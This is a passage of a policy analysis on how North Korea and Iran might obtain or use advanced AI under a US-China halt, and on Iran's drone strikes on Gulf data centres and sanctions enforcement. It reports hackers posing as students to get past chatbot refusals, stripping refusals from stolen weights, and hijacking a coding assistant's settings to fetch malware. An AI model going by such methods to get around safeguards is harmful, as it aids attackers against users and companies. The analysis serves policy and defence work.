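At that speed, 10^22 operations take about a week and 10^24 take about two years. As training methods improve, an equally capable model takes fewer operations and so less time to train. The table applies the threefold yearly fall in operations that Scher and colleagues cite to two models, one that takes 10^24 operations to train today and one that takes 10^26, about the scale of the largest models. It assumes 16 chips for the smaller model and 100 for the larger, a cluster small enough to be hard to find.

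| Years from now | Operations for today's 10^24 model | Time on 16 H100s | Operations for today's 10^26 model | Time on 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 10^26 | 32 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 3.3 × 10^25 | 11 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 80 days | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.5 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 3.7 × 10^24 | 14 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 1.2 × 10^24 | 5 months |

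If the trend continued for four years, an isolated state with a hundred hidden chips could train the equivalent of today's largest models in five months. It would still be far behind the leading companies, which would have used the same improvements on much bigger clusters. But if a treaty stopped the leaders from advancing, the isolated state would catch up with them.

The draft's ban on research into better training methods would not bind a state that hasn't joined the agreement, but it would slow this trend for everyone. The threefold rate depends on researchers around the world, who publish many of their results, and Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. A few dozen researchers in Pyongyang could not keep up that pace alone.

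Either state might still get lucky and discover a much more efficient model design. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2 in one step. Eight people wrote the paper that introduced it. An advance of that size would shorten the two-year run on sixteen chips to about 100 days, and other governments might have no warning.

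Neither country's published research suggests such a discovery is near. North Korea set up an AI research institute in 2013. In a 2024 study for the website 38 North, Hyuk Kim found North Korean scientists applying known methods to war games, nuclear reactor safety and detecting badly worn face masks, sometimes with foreign co-authors. Iran has a larger scientific community but little equipment. When its Simorgh supercomputer opened in 2021, it ran at 0.56 × 10^15 operations a second, about as fast as eight to sixteen H100s on the same high-precision calculations. Iranian developers have mostly adapted foreign models. The Tehran company Part released a Persian version of Meta's Llama 3 in 2024, and in March 2025 the government presented a national AI platform that used open-source software and could run during internet shutdowns.

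### Accounts under false names

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots in North Korea or Iran, but a user with a foreign phone number and a connection through another country can often sign up. The user then has immediate access to a leading model without needing any AI chips. However, the company can read the requests, refuse them and close the account.

AI companies have published more about Iranian users than about almost any others. In February 2024 OpenAI closed the accounts of an Iranian hacking group that had asked for help with code, deceptive emails and hiding malware from detection. That October it reported that members of CyberAv3ngers, the group that tampered with American water utilities in 2023, had asked about default passwords for industrial equipment. OpenAI judged that the answers gave them little they could not have found without AI. In January 2025 Google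 reported that Iranian groups used its Gemini model more than any other state-backed hackers it tracked.

Most of this activity supports deception. Iranian hackers have used Gemini to translate, invent personas and draft persuasive emails. According to Tom's Hardware, North Koreans used it to profile people at security and defence companies, and Iranians used it in much the same way. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told The Record that North Korea and Iran were early to use AI for this kind of deception, while Chinese groups were developing a variety of uses for AI agents.

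Bans hinder these users but don't reliably keep them out. Google found state-backed hackers posing as students or researchers to get past a model's refusals, and it disabled accounts and other assets linked to the activity. In mid-2025 Microsoft reported suspending 3,000 email accounts that North Koreans had created to get remote computing jobs under false identities, a number that suggests they can replace accounts easily.

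Fast detection could still hurt people who depend on a model. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Koreans working under false names at large American companies seemed unable to write code or professional English without its Claude model.

In November 2026 Google described a method that needs no account. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is the latest in a series that, Google said in May, draws on break-ins its analysts have investigated, activity on Gemini and their own research. According to EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026), suspected North Korean hackers posed as recruiters, invited employees of cryptocurrency organisations to fake video calls and persuaded them to run a supposed technical fix. The hackers then changed the victims' settings for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The next time the assistant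 started, it fetched a program that gave the hackers access. Reddy's *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (2026) reports several such break-ins in North America and Europe.

A ban on North Korean customers does not stop this, because the account belongs to the victim. However, the hackers were using the assistant to get into a company and gained no AI capability. Google also found an exposed server with software set up to look for flaws in programs and launch attacks on its own, but did not link it to North Korea.

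### Models that nobody can recall

The best evidence that North Korean hackers run their own models comes from the hackers' mistakes. In August 2026 Genians published a months-long study of logs from servers that Kimsuky used to control its malware. Kimsuky had also written and tested software on these servers, and the logs recorded files, running programs and even typing.

Genians found three programs for running language models on one's own computer. One of them, Ollama, had created the security keys it generates when it first starts, so someone had launched it as well as downloaded it. Another contained a database that the program builds when a user connects documents to the model. Kimsuky routinely steals documents, and a model that can search them would save its analysts a lot of reading. The hackers had also gathered speech-recognition software, Korean-language tutorials and toolkits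 for building AI agents.

Genians found no large training datasets and no newly trained or adapted models, and concluded that Kimsuky was learning to build existing AI into its attacks. Kimsuky also still used hosted models. Someone typed a question in Korean about disabling a feature of Microsoft's antivirus software, translated it with Google Translate and pasted the English into ChatGPT.

Genians attributes the servers to North Korea partly because the typist kept North Korean spellings even after making corrections, and partly because the techniques match those of earlier Kimsuky attacks. Reuters could not independently verify the findings (*North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says*, 2026). Still, logs from the attackers' own machines are much stronger evidence than a suspiciously fluent email.

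Running a large model privately doesn't take much hardware. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fills 1,000 gigabytes. A cluster of sixteen H100s, which the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory and could hold the whole model. At two operations per parameter for each word fragment, the cluster could in theory produce 8,000 fragments a second, enough to serve several hundred users or AI agents at once. Moving data between the chips would reduce that considerably. Smaller, less capable models run on a single gaming graphics card.

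Open-weight models are not far behind the best. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores to calculate that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI (2026) put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Some developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, so the practical gap may be larger. But if Epoch AI's figure holds, by the summer of 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as the best ones on public sale in December 2026.

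North Korea and Iran cannot build frontier AI, because it takes researchers and tens of thousands of chips that they do not have. To use AI that is a few months old, however, they need only an internet connection and, at most, about $500,000 worth of smuggled hardware. Embargoes and inspections therefore help keep them from building frontier AI but do little to stop them from using older AI.

Washington and Beijing could stop companies from releasing more capable open models, but they could not recall those already released. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should halt development before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, because afterwards they would have to control use as well as training. To keep such a model from isolated states, governments would probably have to act before a company publishes its weights.

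### How far AI has entered North Korean hacking

Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (29 October 2026) found that North Korean groups, which the company labels "Sleet", are expanding their use of AI to varying degrees. Microsoft places the most active groups on a four-stage scale, which IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) describes in detail.

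| Stage | Groups | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Operationalized (AI throughout the group's work) | Jade Sleet, Coral Sleet, Jasper Sleet | Three fake companies in one week of June, each with its own websites and profiles; CVs and interview answers for fake job applicants |
| Accelerating | Diamond Sleet, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Sapphire Sleet | Over 100 decoy documents in August and September, some produced by the dozen within minutes |
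| Expanding | Emerald Sleet | Possible AI-generated voices and video |
| Emerging (experiments only) | None | None |

Jade Sleet is Microsoft's name for TraderTraitor, the group the FBI blames for the October 2026 theft from Binance. Microsoft concludes that AI adoption is high overall but that people still direct the operations.

Microsoft has to infer much of this from the hackers' output. It treats a burst of activity, or the creation times recorded in a batch of files, as a sign of AI, which is reasonable but indirect. Emerald Sleet, which ranks lowest on the list, is Microsoft's name for Kimsuky, the group on whose servers Genians found private models. The ranking probably reflects what Microsoft can observe as much as what each group can do. It also measures how widely a group uses AI, and wider use doesn't necessarily mean the group steals more money.

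North Korean hackers appear to be using AI more extensively over time. *N. Korea-backed hacking group uses AI deepfake to target S. Korean institutions* (The Korea Times, 2025) reports that Kimsuky attacked a South Korean military-related organisation with AI-made fake images in July 2025. By August 2026 the group was mass-producing decoy documents with an AI coding agent, so carelessly that Genians found the words "(temporary value)" where a figure should have been. In March 2026 Microsoft (2026) had seen hackers experimenting with AI agents but not yet using them at scale. By late October it had seen Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet using ARTEX, a free tool in which AI agents plan and carry out a break-in.

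ARTEX appeared on GitHub only in July, according to *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI* (Faisal, 2026). North Korean groups took about three months to adopt the tool, which anyone could download. ARTEX uses no new techniques, but in some of the attacks Microsoft studied, the hackers, some of them Chinese, went from a first probe to privileged access within minutes. If lack of skill explains why neither North Korea nor Iran has caused mass casualties by hacking, free tools of this kind could make such attacks more likely even if the two governments' intentions don't change.

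### Stealing the weights

Stealing a leading company's weights would give an isolated state the newest model, possibly one the company had not released. The state could also remove the model's refusals with a small amount of further training. No public evidence shows that North Korea or Iran has stolen such weights.

The size of a model's weights offers some protection against theft. Copying 1,000 gigabytes over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At one megabit a second, the same copy would take three months, which gives the company far more time to notice. Such a limit slows even a thief who has an employee's password.

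North Korea is good at getting such passwords. Its fake remote workers receive legitimate access to their employers' systems, and Microsoft reports that AI lets them keep up the deception cheaply and for long periods. Jade Sleet's recruiting campaign in June approached people working in AI as well as in cybersecurity and cryptocurrency. The hackers may have wanted only cryptocurrency, but an AI engineer who ran their software on a work computer could still have let them into the company's network. Iran's hackers also specialise in impersonation, and they too might need to deceive only one employee to get in.

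An American-Chinese agreement to stop training larger models would make this kind of theft more attractive. At present, a stolen model would probably lose its advantage over free, open models within three to seven months, and a government short of dollars may well prefer to steal from a cryptocurrency exchange. Under a halt, nobody would release a better open model, so the stolen copy would stay ahead until the halt ended. Because the halt would sharply increase the gain from theft without making theft harder, AI companies would need to secure their model weights before it took effect.

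## Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres and what they mean for mutual sabotage

A government that cannot build advanced AI may still be able to wreck the data centres that run it. Before dawn on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Shaheds are cheap propeller aircraft that fly to a set position and explode. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI.

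AWS first mentioned only "objects" that had caused sparks and a fire, then confirmed on 2 March that they were drones, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. The explosions damaged buildings and cut the power, and water used to fight the fire caused further damage. Banks, payment services and ride-hailing apps across the Gulf had problems for more than a day. RUSI calls the strikes the first physical attack on a public cloud, though Russia and Ukraine had already treated each other's data centres as targets.

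Iranian drones struck Amazon's Bahrain site again in April (Tangermann, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, 2026). On 21 July the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force, said it had hit the site with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026).

More than six months after the first attack, AWS still could not repair much of the damage. On 15 September it told customers that it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its UAE zones, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). A zone is a group of one or more data centres, and AWS builds several in each region so that a fire or power failure in one leaves the others running. But in Bahrain the damage spread over several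 zones, which AWS said was more than its services were designed to survive.

### Reasons and threats

Iran gave several reasons for its attacks and made further threats. The table draws on Fortune (2026) for the first attack, CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* for the list of sites, and IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* for the threat to companies. The April entry comes from Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026). The July entry combines CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) with a Russian state newspaper report by Карташов (2026), *Иран нанес удар по дата-центру Amazon в Бахрейне*. The October warning comes from Press TV's *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026).

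| Date in 2026 | Attack or threat | Reason or condition Iran gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Drones hit Amazon sites in the UAE and Bahrain | To find out how the sites support enemy military and intelligence work |
| 11 March | List of 29 American technology sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE | They are "legitimate" targets associated with Israel |
| 31 March | Threat to 18 companies, including Nvidia and the Emirati AI company G42 | One facility for every assassination in Iran |
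| 3 April | Video of the Stargate UAE site in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI and others are developing | If the United States bombs Iranian power and desalination plants |
| 21 July | Missiles hit Amazon's site in Bahrain | Amazon's work for American military intelligence; American attacks on construction sites and civilian areas |
| October | Warning about American data centres, AI facilities and undersea cables | If the United States attacks again |

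The military reason for the strikes is partly plausible. Fortune reports that the American armed forces use AWS for some of their work, including running Anthropic's Claude model for some intelligence tasks. But the Gulf sites may have held no Pentagon data, because the Pentagon normally requires cloud companies to keep it in the United States or on its own bases (*Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, Cobb County Courier). RUSI's analysts think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites held any.

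They find economic aims easier to believe. The Gulf states have spent years promoting themselves as safe for foreign technology companies, and a burning data centre damages that reputation. Dennis Murphy, a doctoral researcher at Georgia Tech, suggests that Iran may have been punishing the Emirates for their ties to Washington. Those ties were unusually visible in AI. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) points out that G42 had to give up Chinese technology to get American chips, and then became one of only two non-American companies on the IRGC's list.

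The threats of 31 March and 3 April had a different purpose from the strikes. Iran was offering to leave data centres alone if its enemies stopped killing its officials and spared its power stations. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) noted that data centres "can be held hostage". It is not clear that the threats worked. By July, according to Карташов, the two sides had attacked water-treatment and desalination plants in Iran and in neighbouring states. Iran does not appear to have attacked Stargate UAE, perhaps because it was bluffing, or because threatening an undamaged data centre gave it more leverage.

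### The Emirates change their plans

Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, is the first phase of a 5-gigawatt campus that Donald Trump and the Emirati leadership unveiled in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The whole campus was to occupy a single site of ten square miles. In September 2026, six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the government was revising the design. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the first phase should go ahead with some added protection, but the rest will probably be spread around the country. Officials are considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, interceptors and jamming equipment, and may put the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

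OpenAI was to be the first tenant and eventually take a fifth of the campus. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, describes the damaged Amazon sites as a test of the region's AI ambitions. The Journal also reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease and that the deal appeared to have stalled. The war is an obvious explanation, but leases this large are hard to negotiate in peacetime too. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making "good progress" in the UAE.

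Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran's attempt to frighten investors failed. The Gulf still has cheap energy, state funds that can wait decades for a return, and a location close to users in South Asia and East Africa. Taiwan built the world's leading chip industry under threat of invasion. Soliman wrote in May, before the July strike and before AWS gave up on restoring the Bahrain data, and later events have weakened his case. According to CNN, insurance for data centres has become much more expensive, and some insurers will not cover certain risks. The Emirates are still building, however, so Iran seems so far to have made the Gulf's AI plans more expensive without stopping them.

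Soliman also thinks that Gulf states can defend data centres. By 6 May Iran had launched 5,208 drones in the war, and 253 of them, about 5 per cent, had struck something. For one large building that never moves, the figure is less comforting. If each drone has a 5 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of n drones does so is

1 − 0.95^n

which is 64 per cent for 20 drones and 95 per cent for 60. Most estimates of a Shahed's price fall between $20,000 and $50,000, so 60 of them would cost at most $3 million. One drone would not destroy a gigawatt campus, and dedicated defences should do better than the average for the whole Gulf. But an attacker can keep trying for as long as the drones last.

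Dispersal helps because an attacker would have to get through the defences of every site to stop the whole project. But the Emirates would have to buy defences for each site, which would cost more than guarding one compact campus. They will probably compromise between the two.

### Attacking data centres without owning any

MAIM is supposed to restrain both sides because each has AI projects that the other can sabotage. Iran had almost no such projects to lose. Stargate UAE's first gigawatt could power roughly 700,000 H100 chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, whereas Iran's Simorgh supercomputer is about as fast as sixteen H100s at most.

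Iran had ordinary data centres of its own, and its enemies hit them. On 11 March a strike on a site linked to Bank Sepah in Tehran interrupted salary payments to the IRGC and the army, according to CSIS. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reports that a strike on 6 April hit the computing centre of Sharif University, which supported Iran's AI platform. The university's president described the loss of servers and decades of research data in an open letter published by Sharif University of Technology (2026). Despite these losses, Iran struck Amazon's site in Bahrain again in July.

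Any punishment heavy enough to stop Iran therefore had to fall on something other than AI. MAIM allows for this, since the top of its escalation ladder includes threats to unrelated assets. But such threats depend on how much else the target has left to lose, and MAIM was supposed to avoid that dependence by making AI projects vulnerable to one another. Emily Harding of CSIS proposes that Washington treat an attack on an important American company's property as an attack on the United States, and answer the first such attack with decisive force. That policy might deter a government at peace, but it would have added little in March 2026, when the United States was already bombing Iran.

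The chip controls that Hendrycks and colleagues propose for isolated states would not stop drone attacks. A weak state also does not have to follow the limits on sabotage that MAIM recommends, such as sparing consumer chatbots. Iran apparently struck the data centres without knowing what was running in them. RUSI notes that even a capable military would struggle to find out, because cloud companies do not publish where customers' work is running and can move it between sites.

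### What hardening does to MAIM

The Emirates' defensive plans also conflict with MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable to attack. The Emirates are considering bunkers because of Iranian drones, but a Chinese intelligence analyst would struggle to tell whether a tunnel in Fujairah full of American chips was built for protection against Iran or China. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that "rumors alone can spark fears" that a rival is preparing a dangerous project.

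This effect has limits, because some defences stop a weak attacker but not a strong one. Jammers and blast-resistant concrete help against drones but much less against China's most advanced missiles. If the Emirates built only these defences, China could still attack the campus but Iran could not, which is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues want. Deep tunnels are a greater obstacle to sabotage, since few countries have bombs like those the United States used in June 2025 against Fordow, the Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain.

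Cyber sabotage also remains possible after most of these changes. Putting a data centre inside a mountain does not stop a rival from bribing an engineer or corrupting training data, and training one model across several sites adds network links for hackers to attack. So the strikes have mainly weakened the threat of physical attack, which is the fallback under MAIM if hacking fails.

### How far the Iranian case carries

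Iran attacked the data centres to hurt its enemies in a war, and it also fired at refineries and hotels. It was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Kutuzov, writing for the investor news site Oninvest, contrasts the Amazon strikes with what he takes to be MAIM's prediction that bombing data centres was unlikely. This is a little unfair, because Hendrycks and colleagues called such attacks "likely unnecessary" for disabling a rival's AI project, not unlikely to happen. The strikes show that a sanctioned state can put large data centres out of action for months, but not whether a government would go to war over a training run.

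Distance is another limit, because an isolated state can threaten only the data centres its neighbours host. Amazon's Gulf sites sold general cloud services, and the largest American training centres are in the United States, far beyond a Shahed's range of roughly 2,000 kilometres. But Soliman counts plans for 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could power about 140,000 H100s. Working together on one model, these could do 10^26 operations in little more than a week. The project's backers mostly talk about running models for the government and businesses, but the hardware could also train them.

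The strongest reason for caution is that Iran was already under attack. When it hit Bahrain in July, American forces had been striking Iran every night for more than a week, as CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Complete 11th Night of Strikes Against Iran* (2026) records, so one more provocation probably seemed to add little risk. AWS opened data centres in Bahrain in 2019 and in the UAE in 2022, and Iran left both alone before the war, even in June 2025, when it fired missiles at an American base in Qatar. It may have feared the consequences, or it may not yet have thought of data centres as targets. Either way, the record fits the idea that rulers who could lose their lives avoid this kind of attack until they think the worst has already started.

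### North Korea's targets

North Korea could do more damage of this kind than Iran did. It has hundreds of short-range missiles, some of which Russia has fired at Ukraine, and artillery within reach of Seoul. In December 2022 five of its small drones crossed into South Korea and one reached the edge of Seoul. South Korean forces failed to shoot any down. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukraine's military intelligence, said in 2025 that Russia had agreed to help North Korea make Shahed-type drones. A 2020 RAND Corporation study of North Korean artillery included a scenario in which it fires on a single large factory for five minutes.

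Targets in South Korea are also becoming more valuable. *Data Center Warfare* (Vogt and Kollars, 2026) argues that new data-centre hubs could change defence planning, particularly in the Indo-Pacific. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to develop data centres in South Korea with Samsung and SK, and Nvidia promised the country more than 260,000 chips. Attacks on South Korea's memory-chip factories would probably be a greater danger to AI worldwide than attacks on its data centres. Samsung and SK hynix make most of the specialised memory in advanced AI chips, largely at South Korean plants within about 150 kilometres of the border with North Korea. Damage to one or two of these plants could slow AI development everywhere, whereas Iran's strikes mostly affected customers in the Gulf.

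Iran struck data centres only once it was at war, though, and North Korea is not at war. Firing missiles at a South Korean memory plant could start the war that three generations of Kims have avoided. A smaller attack is easier to imagine. In November 2010 North Korea shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong, killing four people, and no war followed. It could also hack a data centre or a factory, with less risk than shelling one. Even then, it would have to consider China, which buys a lot of South Korean memory and almost everything North Korea exports.

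## Who would enforce an AI agreement, and what could it offer?

An embargo on AI chips would work against North Korea and Iran only if China enforced it. Almost everything North Korea imports comes from China, and tanker-tracking companies estimated before the 2026 war that China took 80 to 90 per cent of Iran's oil exports. Russia matters less for trade, but it borders North Korea and has a veto in the Security Council. China and Russia used to vote for sanctions on the two states but now obstruct them.

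### The end of the UN panel

For 14 years a UN Panel of Experts investigated how North Korea evaded sanctions, and the Security Council renewed its mandate unanimously each time. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, with 13 members in favour and China abstaining. *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* (United Nations, 2024) reports that the Russian delegate called the panel a weapon and accused it of serving the West. Russia had wanted a one-year limit on the whole sanctions regime in return for renewing the panel. China's delegate also thought sanctions should not be indefinite.

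The American delegate said instead that Russia cast the veto because the panel had started to report on Russia's own violations. South Korea's delegate compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". By then Russia was firing North Korean missiles at Ukraine, so it was buying weapons from the state it was supposed to be policing.

The sanctions remain, because lifting them would take a resolution that Washington could veto. But the panel included Chinese and Russian experts, which made its findings harder for Moscow and Beijing to dismiss, and nothing has replaced it in that respect. In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that some Council members seem to think the team has less authority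 than a body with a UN mandate.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's latest report, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), estimates that North Korea has between 35,600 and 101,280 workers abroad, although the UN required other countries to send them all home by 2019. They earned the country between $450 million and $800 million in 2025, at least about as much as its recorded exports. Roughly 98 per cent of them are in China and Russia. Russia admits some on student visas, and some build military drones in Russian factories.

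The ranges are wide because the team cannot inspect a Chinese factory. According to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026), a Seoul human rights group also found that banned coal exports had recovered, with shipments moving through a network that runs through China and Russia. The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reports that when the team's members and the European Union called for continued enforcement of the sanctions in October 2026, Pyongyang dismissed their statement as a "strategic failure". A similar team for an AI embargo could track chips leaving the factories in Taiwan, but it would need China's help to track them across the Yalu River into North Korea.

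### What the patrons gain and what they have promised

In 2025 North Korea bought $2.19 billion more from China than it sold there, according to KOTRA figures in The Korea Times. It has to pay for the difference with something other than recorded exports. North Korean hackers stole $2.02 billion that year, so stolen money and workers' wages may cover much of it, perhaps with some Chinese credit. If so, Chinese sellers profit indirectly from the thefts. Chinese refiners also profit from Iran's isolation, because they get its oil at a discount when most other buyers fear American sanctions.

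Russia committed to supporting North Korea in a treaty that Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un signed in June 2024. It took effect on 4 December, according to Interfax's *Russia-N. Korea Treaty of Comprehensive Strategic Partnership takes effect* (2024). If an armed invasion puts either country in a state of war, the other must immediately provide military and other assistance, as Arms Control Association's *North Korea, Russia Strengthen Military Ties* reports. The help must comply with the UN Charter's rules on self-defence and with each country's laws, which gives Moscow some room to do less than the wording suggests.

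Several other clauses would complicate an AI agreement. In TRANSCEND Media Service's translation, *Full Text of Russia-North Korea Strategic Agreement* (2024), Article 5 bars each side from joining agreements directed against the other's security or right to develop as it chooses. Pyongyang could argue that this covers a chip embargo. Article 16 bars each side from applying unilateral sanctions to the other. This does not cover Security Council sanctions, but Moscow would probably consider an embargo run by Washington and Beijing unilateral. Article 10, which encourages joint research in artificial intelligence, is the least worrying for now because Russia is itself under Western chip controls and has little advanced hardware to share.

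Russia's promise of military help to North Korea matters because the MIRI draft treaty permits missile strikes on a non-party's data centres. China's 1961 treaty with North Korea also promises military help. China would be unlikely to honour that promise for a data centre it had agreed should not exist, but Russia would not have agreed to that unless it had joined the AI treaty too.

Iran has weaker protection. Its 2025 treaty with Russia does not promise military help, and neither Russia nor China joined the fighting when the United States and Israel attacked in 2026. They have supported it with arms and votes instead. In a speech reported by VOA, an American ambassador accused Russia of acquiring Iranian ballistic missiles and of sending Iran attack helicopters in January 2026, both in breach of UN resolutions.

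### Sanctions that returned on paper

The 2015 Iran deal included a snapback procedure meant to keep a veto from blocking enforcement. Iran's supporters would need nine votes in the Security Council to stop the old sanctions from returning, whereas a single veto can normally block sanctions. Mishra (2025) reports that only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan supported continued relief when the Council voted in September 2025. Nine members voted against it, and in the Western interpretation the sanctions returned that month.

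Russia and China have refused to accept that result. In their *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, the Chinese, Iranian and Russian representatives at the UN argued that Britain, France and Germany had stopped keeping their side of the deal and so could not use its procedures (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025). The complaint has some basis, since the Europeans had failed to deliver most of the trade that Iran expected. But American sanctions were the main reason, and Iran had by then exceeded every important limit on enrichment.

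China and Russia then stopped the sanctions committee from working. The dispute over who should lead it held up appointments to all the Council's committees for 2026, and The National (2026) quotes the elected members calling this the longest delay in the Council's history. In March, when the United States held the Council's presidency, it took on the chair's role and drafted the committee's report, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The committee works by consensus, so China and Russia could object to that as well. They could not stop the Council from discussing the matter, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes, and they lost the procedural vote 11 to 2, Al-Monitor (2026) reports.

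Eleven members of the UN Security Council voted for an American proposal to extend the mandate of its expert panel on Iran sanctions, but Russia and China vetoed it on 17 September 2026, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The National reports that a week earlier Russia's envoy had said Moscow would not allow sanctions on Tehran to return "under any circumstances".

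The drafters of an AI agreement could copy the snapback, so that penalties for a violation would take effect without a vote. But Chinese customs officers and Russian banks would still have to apply them, and they take orders from their own governments.

### When Russia and China voted for sanctions

The Security Council unanimously passed ten sanctions resolutions against North Korea between 2006 and 2017 (listed by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). Russia and China also voted for all four rounds of sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010. CSIS's *Russia's Veto* (2024) calls the North Korean measures, which Russia helped to create, "the most robust sanctions regime in history".

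China had clear reasons to cooperate on sanctions in 2017. North Korea's largest nuclear test shook towns on the Chinese side of the border, Donald Trump was threatening war, and Washington had started to penalise Chinese banks that dealt with Pyongyang. Yet China and Russia would not risk the regime's collapse. In September 2017 the United States proposed a complete oil embargo and a freeze on Kim Jong Un's personal assets, but dropped both to win their votes. The cooperation ended in May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, when China and Russia vetoed new sanctions over North Korean missile launches.

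An embargo on AI chips would be much easier for China to accept than the oil embargo it refused. Without oil, North Korea's economy might collapse and send refugees into China, but the country already manages almost entirely without advanced chips. China could also enforce a chip embargo at its own border, without a UN resolution. So a Chinese government that was seriously afraid of AI would have little reason not to impose one.

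It is less clear what would cause that fear. North Korean nuclear tests registered on seismographs around the world, but a training run produces no such signal. CyberScoop's 2023 article *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* makes a similar comparison with Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which gave governments an unmistakable reason to control nuclear weapons. AI has become far more capable since then, and both governments now treat it as a security matter, but no AI disaster on that scale has occurred.

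Russia has less to gain from cooperating. It has no leading AI companies to restrain, so it would have little to trade in a halt, and it needs North Korean soldiers and weapons. In July 2026, Ukraine alleged that Russia was preparing to receive another 30,000 troops, according to Security Council Report. The end of the war in Ukraine would probably change Russian policy more than fear of AI would. China seems more likely to return to enforcement, and its help would matter more, because chips are much easier to smuggle from China than from Russia.

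### How the two states vote on military AI

North Korea and Iran have already had to take positions on military AI at the UN General Assembly. The resolutions in the table called for reports, opinions and consultations but placed no limits on any country.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Abstained | Abstained |
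| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Against | Abstained |
| AI in the military domain, December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 | Against | Abstained |

North Korea voted with Russia and Belarus on the second resolution and with Russia alone on the third. Russia objected that the subject belonged with an expert group in Geneva, which meets under a treaty on conventional weapons and decides by consensus. That cannot be North Korea's whole reason, because neither it nor Iran belongs to that treaty. North Korea moved from abstaining to opposing within six months of its treaty with Russia, in which the two countries promise to cooperate in international organisations. Its votes may therefore reflect loyalty to Moscow more than any view about AI.

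Iran abstained on the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, as did China, Israel and Saudi Arabia. These countries have little in common on security, so it is hard to infer Iran's reasons from the vote alone. In disarmament talks generally, Iran objects to rules that let rich countries withhold civil technology from poorer ones, and it would probably object to a chip embargo for the same reason. Voting against such resolutions is no longer a sign of isolation, since the United States joined Russia and North Korea in opposing another in late 2025.

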